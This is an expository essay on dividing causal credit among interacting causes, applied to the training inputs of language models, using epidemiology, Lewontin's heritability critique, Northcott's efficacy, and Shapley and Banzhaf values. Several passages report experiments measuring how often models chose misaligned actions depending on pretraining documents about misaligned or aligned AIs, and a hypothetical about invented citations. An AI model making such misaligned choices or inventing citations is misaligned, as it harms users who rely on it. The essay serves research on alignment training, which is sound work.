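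Tice and colleagues also found a reversal. They trained another model on the unfiltered corpus plus documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. They then gave this model and the one trained on the unfiltered corpus alone the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows misalignment on the article questions. The post-trained models were told "You are an AI assistant."

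| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| With misalignment documents | 50.8% | 26.8% |

The documents raised misalignment by about 6 points before post-training and left it 14 points lower afterwards. It was also 8 to 16 points lower under the three other system prompts the researchers tried.

Converting these four rates to another scale that preserves their order, such as logarithms or log-odds, doesn't change the direction of the documents' effect. It stays positive before post-training, because 50.8 still converts to a higher number than 44.7, and it stays negative afterwards. The effects would add only if the documents had the same effect before and after post-training, so no such scale can remove the interaction.

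Changing the scale doesn't strengthen the evidence for the reversal, though. The later decrease is large, but the initial increase appears only on the article questions (on the textbook questions, the rates before post-training are 39.6% and 40.1%). Again, there is only one training run per corpus. The reversal also disappears when the researchers add the misalignment documents only near the end of pretraining. Those models are worse than the unfiltered one both before and after post-training.

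Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behavior early may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to target. They also report that the model trained on misalignment documents throughout became much less misaligned early in the last tenth of pretraining, and they can't explain why, since the proportion of those documents hadn't changed.

The documents about aligned AIs had a more consistent effect. With the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant," the post-trained model that had seen them chose the misaligned action 9.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the unfiltered model. Other kinds of post-training may erase such effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes later work in which the effects of similar documents sometimes persisted through reinforcement learning and sometimes faded when developers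 trained a model to reason.

Rescaling also cannot remove the interaction when two inputs are exactly jointly necessary. Three of the four cells are zero, so any rescaling gives those three the same number, and the fourth still differs. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns "borderline nonremovable" because they rest on an exact equality that is hard to establish from data. If a developer tested 100 responses from each model, the three with invented-citation rates of 0.01%, 0.5% and 1% would probably produce zero or one invented citation each, while the fourth would produce about 34. The developer could easily conclude that the corpus and the reward model were jointly necessary, although their effects add exactly in log-odds.

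### Is there a right scale?

Someone who cares about harm has a good reason to use probability, because expected damage is proportional to the rate of misaligned choices if each does the same damage. Over a million decisions like those in the article questions, filtering would prevent 138,000 misaligned choices without the added documents and 50,000 with them. A developer who has already added the documents should weigh the cost of filtering against preventing those 50,000 choices, regardless of the proportional reduction. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar point about public health, where probability is useful because differences in it correspond to numbers of people at risk.

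The interaction can also depend on which event's probability we measure. Suppose one invented citation ruins a whole task, and each response in the task carries the same independent risk. For the four models in the citation example, the next table gives the percentage of tasks that contain at least one invented citation.

| | 1 response per task | 100 responses per task | 1,000 responses per task |
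|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus, neutral reward | 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| First corpus, flawed reward | 0.5 | 39.3 | 99.3 |
| Second corpus, neutral reward | 1.0 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| Second corpus, flawed reward | 33.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Interaction, in points | +32.1 | −1.7 | −89.8 |

The two changes look jointly necessary for single responses, nearly additive for tasks of 100 responses, and overdetermined for tasks of 1,000. All three columns measure expected harm in percentage points, so choosing a scale based on harm requires specifying what counts as one harm.

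The case for log-odds is that they may predict untested combinations. In the citation example, a developer who knew only the first three cells would correctly predict 33.6% for the fourth by assuming that effects add in log-odds, but would predict 1.5% by assuming that they add in percentage points. For the corpora of Tice and colleagues, adding the effects of both changes in log-odds predicts 5.3% on the article questions and 2.6% on the textbook questions. The measured rates were 4.2% and 4.0%, so these predictions are fairly close, whereas adding percentage points predicts negative rates for both. The match may be partly luck, however, because the formula for reward training gives no reason to expect two changes to a pretraining corpus to add in log-odds.

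Logarithmic scales also give a lot of weight to rare events. A drop from 1% to 0.01% is about as large in log-odds as a drop from 50% to 1%. Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the reward formula in reverse to calculate what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. The raw differences in log-probability were large for junk words that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted each difference by the word's average probability in the two models.

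Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists, since effects that add at one level of description may interact at another. They recommend checking whether a pattern holds across several plausible scales. Berrington de González and Cox would rather accept an interaction than remove it by switching to a scale that nobody can interpret. They also warn that a researcher who took seriously only the interactions that reverse an effect would miss other important ones.

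When effects add on some scale, the total can be divided on that scale. In the citation example, the corpus accounts for 54% of the total shift in log-odds and the reward model for 46%. This doesn't mean that 54% of the invented citations came from the corpus, because undoing either change would eliminate nearly all of them.

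## Can each of several interacting causes be given a share?

The simplest way to assign shares is by removal effect, but when inputs interact, the shares may not add up to 100%. If a behavior needs a principle, a set of seed prompts and a filter, each gets 100%, for a total of 300%. If either a filter or a reward model would be enough to make a model polite, both get zero.

Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they estimate what fraction of a disease is due to smoking, asbestos or some other exposure. They usually still give each exposure a fraction, but don't expect the fractions to add up to 100%.

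### Why attributable fractions can exceed 100%

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, illustrate this with invented ten-year risks of lung cancer. The risk is 1 in 1,000 for people who neither smoked nor breathed asbestos, 5 in 1,000 for those who only breathed asbestos, 10 in 1,000 for those who only smoked, and 35 in 1,000 for those who did both. They assume that the groups don't differ in other relevant ways and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer.

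Suppose that 35 of 1,000 people who smoked and were exposed to asbestos got cancer. Without smoking, 5 would have got it, so removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Without asbestos, 10 would have got it, so removing asbestos would prevent 25 cases, or 71%. The two fractions add up to 157%.

A model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976 explains the excess. Rothman defined a sufficient cause as a complete set of conditions that is certain to produce the disease. Epidemiologists draw each one as a pie, with a slice for every condition in the set. A person gets the disease as soon as one pie is complete, and taking away any slice of that pie prevents it, unless another pie is complete too. Since nobody knows all the conditions, each pie includes a slice for unknown background factors. Four kinds of pie account for the 35 cases:

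| Sufficient cause | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background factors alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos and background factors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Smoking and background factors | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Smoking, asbestos and background factors | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 25 |

The 21 cases in the fourth row count toward both fractions, because removing either exposure would have prevented them. Each fraction correctly gives the share of cases we could prevent by removing that exposure. The fractions would add up to 100% only if there were exactly one way to prevent each case.

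However, the four risks don't determine how many cases belong in each row, just as average rates don't determine how many test prompts need both inputs. If either exposure alone would have been enough for 3 of the 1,000 people, the number who need both would have to be 24 instead of 21 to produce the same risks. Removing smoking would still prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would still prevent 25, so the removal effects are better established than any count of jointly caused cases.

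The slices of a pie don't have to be in place at the same time. Pearce and Greenland describe someone who gets lung cancer because they smoked between the ages of 18 and 20 and worked with asbestos between 45 and 65. Similarly, a document from pretraining and a reward from the last day of reinforcement learning can belong to the same sufficient cause of a model's answer. We can't learn how they worked together just from finding that both were necessary.

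### Bricks, mortar and variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought it was a mistake to ask for shares when causes interact. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say that a certain number of inches of someone's height came from genes and the rest from the environment.

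Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by studying differences between people. They asked how much of the variance in height (the average squared distance from the mean) is associated with differences in genes. That share, the genetic variance divided by the total variance, is called heritability. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

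Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, which shows how organisms with each genotype (particular set of genes) develop in each environment. It is the biological counterpart of the value function. He plots the measured survival of fruit fly larvae raised at three temperatures, with one line for each genotype. Many of the lines cross, so the genotype that survives better at one temperature may survive worse at another.

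Lewontin's essay has no numerical example, but we can test the claim with a small invented table from Northcott (2006), *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, which gives the yields of two plant strains in two greenhouses.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the plants are split evenly between two strains, and growers keep the same proportion of each strain in old greenhouses. The next table shows how the variance in yield divides for three values of that proportion.

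| | 10% in old greenhouses | 50% in old greenhouses | 90% in old greenhouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to strain | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Share due to greenhouse | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Share due to interaction | 33% | 80% | 33% |
| Strain with the higher average yield | Old | Neither | New |

When half the plants are in each kind of greenhouse, both strains have an average yield of 5, so the "genetic" share of the variance is zero. When 90% are in old greenhouses, the averages are 4.2 for the old strain and 7.4 for the new one, and the genetic share is 59%, although the plants respond to each greenhouse as before. The share is also 59% when only 10% are in old greenhouses, but then the old strain does better, so a grower can't use the share to decide which strain to buy.

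Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variance need not reduce the variance by that source's share. In the plant example, with half the plants in each kind of greenhouse, the variance is 5 and the genetic share is zero. If every grower switched to the new strain, there would be no genetic differences left, but half the plants would yield 8 and half would yield 2, so the variance would rise to 9.

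Lewontin mainly criticized the inference that if a trait is highly heritable, changing the environment is pointless. He pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely when the environment changes, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. His one exception was the case where genes and environment have additive effects, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and it doesn't matter which environments are common.

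The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability against this criticism. Oftedal (2005) sets out Sesardic's replies in *Heritability and Genetic Causation* and finds the first convincing. Sesardic argues that a causal claim can be true of one population without being true of others. If genetic differences make a difference to yield under present conditions, they are causes of yield under those conditions.

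Sesardic also argues that heritability estimates should carry over to similar environments even without additivity, and that additivity may be fairly common. Oftedal is more doubtful, because it is hard to tell whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter for a complex trait, and because Sesardic has no direct evidence that human behavioral traits are additive. Oftedal adds that it is also very hard to show by experiment that they are not. Sesardic's last reply is that heritability is useful in several kinds of research. Oftedal traces much of this dispute to different purposes, since Lewontin was worried about the use of heritability in social policy.

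Oftedal explains why Sesardic and Lewontin disagree about causation by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause, and the computer's wiring and software are structuring causes. Heritability studies treat genetic differences as the trigger and take everything else as given. Sesardic is content with that approach, but Lewontin wants to know what happens when the structuring causes change.

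Developers who test a principle on a single pretrained model are in Sesardic's position. They can learn whether the principle changes that model's behavior, which is a genuine causal finding. But they can't assume the finding carries over to another pretrained model, even a similar one. Christian and colleagues, for instance, found that the same preference data moved Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in opposite directions.

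### Contributing and making a difference

Some joint causes have separate contributions. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. We can calculate each force without knowing the other and then add them to get the total, so the question has an answer.

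We can ask whether genes or fertilizer makes more difference to how tall corn plants grow, even though no law gives a plant's height from its genes alone. Northcott adapts an example of Sober's with three strains of corn and three fertilizers. The best strain grows 10 centimeters taller than the worst with any of the fertilizers, and the best fertilizer adds 60 centimeters to any strain compared with the worst. If all nine combinations are equally common, fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance in height.

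Although these effects are additive, we can't use them to work out how much of a 145-centimeter plant's height came from fertilizer and how much from genes, because there would be no plant without genes. Additivity lets us divide the difference in height between two plants, but not the height of one plant. The same limit applies to the additive example at the start of this discussion, in which input A added 20 percentage points and input B added 30. We can use those figures to divide the gain over a model trained with neither input, but not to divide the whole behavior among A, B and the pretrained model, without which there would be no responses to count.

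Sober concluded that science has no single way to apportion causal responsibility, because physicists and biologists understand the problem differently. Northcott thinks that one measure works for both:

efficacy of a cause = effect with the cause − effect with a chosen alternative in its place

A cause's efficacy is the difference it makes compared with a specified alternative, with everything else kept as constant as possible. This is the removal effect, except that we must say what replaces the cause. If the alternative to the 145-centimeter plant's environment is interstellar space, the environment's efficacy is the full 145 centimeters. The efficacy of its genes is also 145 centimeters if the alternative is no genes. But if we compare its fertilizer with the average of the other two fertilizers, the efficacy is 45 centimeters, and the same comparison for its strain gives 7.5 centimeters.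 Genes and environment are therefore equally indispensable, and the choice of fertilizer matters more than the choice of strain. Both statements are true because they involve different alternatives.

The measure also helps with overdetermined outcomes. In another of Sober's examples, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot clearly caused the death, yet it made no difference to whether Moriarty died. On Northcott's account, the shot's efficacy is 1 compared with nobody shooting, and 0 compared with Watson shooting instead. Northcott admits that the first comparison is controversial, because many philosophers would say that if Holmes hadn't fired, Watson would have.

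The polite model at the start of this section is similar. The filter made no difference compared with a pipeline that kept the reward model, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to drop only the filter. Compared with a pipeline that had neither the filter nor the reward model, the filter accounted for the whole difference, and a developer needs this comparison to know whether the filter can produce politeness.

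Northcott's efficacies don't have to add up to the total effect. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott 2012) gives invented earnings of 2 units for black people without a college education, 3 for black people with one, 3 for white people without one, and 7 for white people with one. For a white graduate, going to college made a difference of 4 units, and so did being white. Northcott sees no contradiction in two effects of 4 units on earnings of 7, because there is no "fixed pie" of causal credit to divide. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008) suggests that each efficacy can also be expressed as a fraction of the total effect. Each of our three jointly necessary inputs would then get 100%, as before.

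The size of a cause also doesn't show how much difference it made. Most historians agree that neither the British nor the Prussians could have defeated Napoleon at Waterloo without the other. If so, Northcott argues, they were equally important to the victory, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. Similarly, a pretraining corpus of trillions of words and a set of 2,000 training examples can be equally important to a behavior that requires both.

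Judging importance by the order in which causes act is also a mistake. Online advertisers often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement a customer clicked. As Luo and colleagues point out, this ignores earlier advertisements that made the customer more likely to respond to the last one. Some historians make the opposite mistake and treat the earliest cause as the most important. Northcott describes a chain in which the first event raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 20% and a later one raises it from 20% to 70%. The later event matters more here, but the increases could just as easily be reversed. So the fact that pretraining comes first and reinforcement learning comes last doesn't make either one the main cause of a model's behavior.

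Northcott and Lewontin disagree less than it seems. Northcott shows that we can measure the effect of each cause in a single case, as long as we specify the alternative to compare it with. But each result is the answer to a separate question, and the measure gives us no way to convert the results into shares of a whole.

### Rules that produce shares anyway

A simple way to make the shares total 100% is to treat the interaction as a separate item. In the lung cancer example, both exposures together raise the risk by 34 per 1,000. Asbestos alone adds 4, smoking alone adds 9, and the interaction adds the remaining 21. The shares are therefore 12% for asbestos, 26% for smoking and 62% for the interaction.

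This works less well for jointly necessary inputs. If a principle and a set of seed prompts produce a behavior in 60% of responses when used together and in 0% when used separately, the interaction's share is 100% and each input's share is zero. That is accurate, but it only restates that both inputs are necessary.

The interaction's share also depends on where we start. The calculation above starts with neither input and adds them. If we use the same four cells but start with both inputs and remove them, we lose 60 points whether we remove the principle, the prompts, or both. The interaction is now −60, or −100% of the change, because removing either input is enough to cause the whole loss.

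The average effect of one exposure in a population also depends on how common the other one is. Suppose smokers and nonsmokers are equally likely to have breathed asbestos. If 10% of a workforce has breathed it, smoking raises the average risk by 11.1 per 1,000, and 19% of that increase comes from the interaction. If 90% has, smoking raises the average risk by 27.9 per 1,000, and 68% of the increase comes from the interaction. Lewontin found the same problem with shares of variance.

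In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because the result already depends on each of their votes. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

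This measure handles overdetermined behaviors better than removal effects do. If a filter and a reward model are each enough to ensure politeness, each would have a responsibility of 1/2 instead of zero. But jointly necessary inputs still get 1 each, and the eleven voters' responsibilities add up to almost 2. The measure shows how close each cause came to being decisive, which isn't the same as its share of the outcome.

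Luo and colleagues produce shares that add up to 100%. They consider a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and got lung cancer. If only one of the exposures mattered, it gets all the responsibility. If the cancer required both, or if either would have been enough, each gets half. If the worker would have got cancer anyway, neither gets any. Since nobody knows which case applies to the worker, they average the shares across all the cases, weighting each case by how likely it is for someone with both exposures and the disease.

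They make several assumptions. Smoking and asbestos exposure must not affect each other, and people with different exposures must not differ in other ways that affect their risk, except for characteristics the researchers have taken into account. Neither exposure may prevent cancer in anyone, a condition called monotonicity. The equal split is an assumption too. Together they give:

smoking's share = (risk with both + risk with smoking only − risk with asbestos only − risk with neither) / (2 × risk with both)

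Swapping smoking and asbestos in the formula gives asbestos's share. The remainder, attributed to background factors, is the risk with neither exposure divided by the risk with both. For two causes, each cause's share is its Shapley value as a fraction of the total risk. In a Norwegian study, the risks were 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. The formula therefore assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to background factors.

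The four risks are enough to calculate each exposure's share, even though they show only that between 67% and 79% of cancers in people with both exposures required both. Suppose we add one person for whom either exposure would have been enough to cause cancer. To keep the four risks unchanged, we must also add one person who needed both exposures and remove one who needed smoking in particular and one who needed asbestos in particular. Smoking gains half a case from each person we add and loses a whole case when we remove the person who needed smoking, so its total stays the same.

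The result depends heavily on the rule for splitting responsibility, even when the data are the same. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that gives more weight to a person's underlying vulnerability, and smoking's share falls to 33%. Its share is 40–41% under a rule that is harsher on employers and 61–62% under one that is harsher on smokers. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

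We can apply the equal-split formula to the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, who filtered stories about badly behaved AI systems out of a corpus and added documents about well-behaved ones. Before any post-training, the share of aligned answers to the article questions was 55.3% with neither change, 69.1% with filtering, 90.8% with the added documents and 95.8% with both. For an aligned answer from the model with both changes, the formula assigns 10% of the credit to filtering, 32% to the documents and 58% to neither.

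These figures depend on the monotonicity assumption, which would fail if filtering made the model give a misaligned answer to even a few questions it would otherwise have answered well. The assumption is clearly wrong for some training inputs. An inoculation prompt, for example, reduces the bad behavior a model would otherwise learn from flawed examples, so it can't receive a positive share of the blame for that behavior.

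### One trained model or many training runs?

Lewontin's argument about bricks and mortar concerns a single wall, so it applies to a single trained model. If the principle and the seed prompts were both necessary for the model to refuse bribes, we could not discover a share for either by studying the model more closely. The effect of removing each one is still well defined, but measuring it requires training runs with different inputs.

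His argument about variance applies to a collection of training runs. Suppose a company has trained many models, half of them with the principle, and chose independently which ones also got the prompts. The refusal rate is 60% for models with both the principle and the prompts and zero for the rest. If half the models had the prompts, the variance in refusal rates divides equally between the principle, the prompts and the interaction. If 90% had the prompts, the principle's share rises to 82%, while the prompts and the interaction get 9% each. Every model that refuses bribes still needed both inputs, so these shares don't show that the principle matters nine times as much as the prompts. The percentages could explain why this company's models differ, but they would be a poor guide to which input it could safely drop.

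Developers can run experiments that human geneticists can't. Lewontin noted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise the same person in several environments. That is partly why Sesardic and his critics couldn't settle how common additivity is. Developers can train the same starting model with different combinations of inputs and measure the value function directly. They can then calculate the variance shares for any mixture of training runs, but those shares add no information about how the inputs work.

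Developers also have an advantage over epidemiologists, who see each patient under only one combination of exposures. Luo and colleagues need monotonicity and averages because they can't know what would have happened to a particular worker without asbestos. But a developer can put the same question to four models: one trained with neither input, two with one input each, and one with both. If only the model trained with both refuses the bribe, its refusal on that question required both inputs. The developer can also check monotonicity by looking for questions where adding an input makes a refusal disappear.

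Chance limits what a developer can learn this way about one released model. A model trained with a different random seed might have answered differently, and even a single model can give different answers to the same question. The developer may therefore learn only how likely the model would have been to refuse without the principle. Pearce and Greenland note that epidemiologists have developed a version of their framework that gives each person a probability of disease under each combination of exposures, instead of a fixed outcome.

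More runs and more samples would make those probabilities more precise, but they wouldn't show how to split the credit for a refusal that needed both inputs. In that case, the results for the principle and the prompts are symmetric, so any reason to give one of them more than half the credit would have to come from outside the experiment.

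## What does a Shapley value divide among training inputs?

If a refusal needed both the principle and the seed prompts, an even split is the only division that treats them alike. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley extended this idea to any number of contributors, including those that contribute unequally, in his work on cooperative games. In such a game, a group of players earns a payoff together, and each smaller group could have earned some payoff on its own. If the players are training inputs and the payoff is the behavior measure, the game is the value function. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) traces the use of Shapley values for training data to 2019 and reports rapid adoption since.

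### The formula

Suppose a developer adds the inputs to a pipeline one at a time, in a random order, and trains a new model after each addition. Each input gets credit for the change it produces when added. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders.

Many orders put the same inputs ahead of a given input, so we can group them. The letter S will stand for seed prompts in the examples below, so here T stands for a set of inputs:

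φ(i) = sum over all T of [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

In this formula, φ(i) is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and T runs through every set of the other inputs, including the empty set. |T| is the number of inputs in T, and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of possible orders of all the inputs. The inputs in T can arrive before i in |T|! orders, and the rest can follow in (n − |T| − 1)! orders. The fraction is therefore the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i.

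With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of an input's effect alone and its effect when the other is present. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering the corpus lowered misalignment on the article questions by 13.8 points without the added documents and 5.0 points with them, so filtering's Shapley value is 9.4 points. Adding the documents lowered it by 35.5 points without filtering and 26.7 with it, so their value is 31.1. The two values sum to 40.5 points, which equals the drop from 44.7% with neither change to 4.2% with both.

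The orders are used only for averaging and don't have to match the order of training. A pipeline without seed prompts still pretrains the model first and applies the reward model last.

### What the four conditions assume

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a payoff among players satisfies four conditions, which *1-convex extensions of incomplete cooperative games and the average value* (2021) lists as efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. Applying each condition to training inputs requires a further assumption.

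Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs). Game theorists usually set the payoff of an empty group to zero, but a model trained with none of the chosen inputs already behaves in some way. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) estimates Shapley values for nine sources of preference data, with the base model as the empty set. Efficiency then divides only the change from the base model, and the pretraining corpus gets no share of it. Because the shares add up to the whole change, none of it is left to assign separately to the interaction between inputs. Efficiency also assumes that there is a total to divide, which Northcott denies when he says that causal credit is not a "fixed pie".

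Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the other inputs changes the behavior measure by the same amount. The inputs' size, cost and purpose are irrelevant. Without symmetry, jointly necessary inputs need not get equal shares. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) considers the product of three variables that all equal 1, and describes a method that gives the third variable all the credit, though the shares still add up to the total.

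The null player condition gives zero to an input that never changes the measure, whichever other inputs are present. This includes combinations of inputs that nobody would train on, so an input that makes no difference to the actual pipeline can still get a share because it would change the measure in another. An input can also get zero without being a null player. Suppose a behavior appears in 0% of responses with neither A nor B, 40% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 20% with both. A raises the rate by 40 points when B is absent and lowers it by 40 when B is present, so its Shapley value is zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) similarly proves that when Shapley values are used to explain a model's predictions, a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one doesn't.

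Additivity requires that when a measure is the sum of two others, each input's share of that measure equals the sum of its shares of the other two. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defends this for training data on the grounds that a model's test score is usually a sum over test examples. An input's Shapley value for the refusal rate on 100 prompts is then the average of its values for the individual prompts.

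This works for rates but not for log-odds, because the log-odds of an average rate are not the average of the log-odds. The scale can also change the shares. In the earlier example of invented citations, the second corpus accounted for 54% of the shift in log-odds, but by Shapley value it accounted for 51% of the increase in percentage points.

### Different structures with the same shares

Suppose a pipeline has a principle P, seed prompts S and a filter F. Every response shows the behavior when all three are present, and none does when all three are absent. The table gives three ways this could happen.

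| | All three necessary | Each adds a third | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one input | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two inputs | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Removal effect of each | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in every column, but a developer who wants to remove the behavior would need to act differently in each case. If all three inputs are necessary, removing whichever one the developer needs least is enough. If each input adds a third of the behavior, each removal takes away that third. If any one input suffices, removing one or two has no effect. A developer who wants to keep the behavior has to keep all three inputs when all are necessary, but can drop any two when one suffices.

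Shapley values are unequal when the inputs have different roles. Suppose the behavior needs P and at least one of S and F. For instance, P might be a principle that forbids bribes, and the bribery examples could come either from seed prompts about bribes (S) or from a filter that picks out the few relevant examples in a general dataset (F). The three inputs can be added in six orders. In two of them P comes first, and the behavior is completed by S in one and by F in the other. In the other four, P is added after S or F and completes the behavior itself. The shares are therefore 2/3 for P and 1/6 each for S and F.

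If P is enough by itself, and S and F together are also enough, the shares of P, S and F are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. P completes the behavior when it arrives first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. When P arrives last, S and F have already completed the behavior, and whichever of them came second gets the credit. But removing P changes nothing here, whereas in the bribery example it eliminates the behavior.

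If we instead started with the full pipeline, removed the inputs one at a time and credited each with the resulting drop, the average would be the same, because every order of removal is an order of arrival reversed. When all three inputs are necessary, the first removal destroys the whole behavior, and when any one suffices, the first addition creates it. This is why the two structures give the same Shapley values.

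More generally, Shapley values discard most of the information in the value function. As *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) explains, specifying a game with n players takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty set of players, while a rule for sharing the payoff returns only n. This reduces seven numbers to three for three inputs, and 511 to nine for the nine data sources of Tamine and colleagues.

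### Main terms, joint terms and interaction indices

We can keep the missing information by writing the value function as a sum of terms, as Heidari and colleagues do for groups of training data. Each input has a main term, which is its effect when every other input is absent. Each pair has a joint term, which is the four-cell interaction when the remaining input is absent. The term for all three inputs is the total change minus the main terms and the pair terms. A term counts toward v(T) only if all its inputs are in T, and each value function has exactly one such expansion.

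If P, S and F are all necessary, the triple term is 1 and all other terms are zero. If each adds a third, the main terms are 1/3 each and the joint terms are zero. If any one suffices, the main terms are 1 each, the pair terms are −1 each and the triple term is 1, which sum to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If the behavior needs P and at least one of S and F, the PS and PF terms are 1 each, the triple term is −1 and the rest are zero.

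The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the basic rule that, in a game whose value is 1 only when every member of a set is present, each member gets 1 divided by the set's size. In the bribery example, P gets half of each pair term and a third of the triple term, or 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. S gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The expansion separates the size of each joint term, which the training runs determine, from the equal split, which is a convention.

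The terms start from an empty pipeline, which is a disadvantage because a behavior with three necessary inputs then has one nonzero term and a behavior with three sufficient inputs has seven, even though the two structures are mirror images. The Shapley interaction index of a pair avoids this by averaging the pair's interaction over sets of the other inputs. With three inputs, it is the mean of the pair's interaction without the third input and its interaction with it. A positive index means that the two inputs mostly reinforce each other, and a negative index means that they mostly substitute for or work against each other.

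*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses these indices to build n-Shapley values. They were designed to explain a model's predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for training inputs. The n is the size of the largest group that gets its own value, so 1-Shapley values are the ordinary ones. For 2-Shapley values, each pair gets its interaction index, and each single input gets its ordinary Shapley value minus half the index of every pair it belongs to. The values of all the inputs and pairs still add up to the total change.

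| Structure | Shapley values of P, S, F | Interaction indices of PS, PF, SF | 2-Shapley values of P, S, F alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/6, −1/6, −1/6 |
| Each adds a third | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one suffices | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1/2, −1/2, −1/2 | 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 |
| P with S or F | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
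| P alone, or S with F | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −1/2, −1/2, 1/2 | 7/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

The pair indices distinguish all five structures. In the bribery example, a developer can see from the index of −1/2 for S and F that one may compensate for the other's absence, so testing them one at a time could be misleading.

The last column is harder to interpret because each input gets −1/6 when all three are necessary, although no input ever makes the behavior less common. These values are negative because 2-Shapley values have no term for a joint effect of three inputs. The pair indices add up to 3/2, so the single-input values must add up to −1/2 to keep the total at 1. With 3-Shapley values, the negative values disappear and we get back the main and joint terms of the expansion.

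But by then there are seven numbers again. Bordt and von Luxburg show that different functions can share the same n-Shapley values whenever n is smaller than the number of inputs, so only the full set determines the function. Stopping at pairs may still be a good compromise, since nine inputs would then require 45 numbers instead of 511.

### The Banzhaf value

If we drop efficiency, many rules satisfy the other three conditions. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, explain that each of them is a weighted average of an input's effects on the sets it could join, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. The removal effect is one such rule, with all the weight on the set of all other inputs. Another is the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s for measuring power in weighted voting. It gives every set the same weight:

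Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all T of [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

This is the average effect of an input when a coin toss decides whether each of the others is present. It is also the input's main effect in a full factorial experiment. For three inputs, the weights are as follows.

| | Effect when added to nothing | Effect when added to each single other input | Effect when added to both others |
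|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all three inputs are necessary, each makes a difference to only one of the four sets it could join, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the total is 3/4. The values are the same when any one input suffices. In the additive case, each input gets 1/3. In the bribery example, P gets 3/4, and S and F get 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4.

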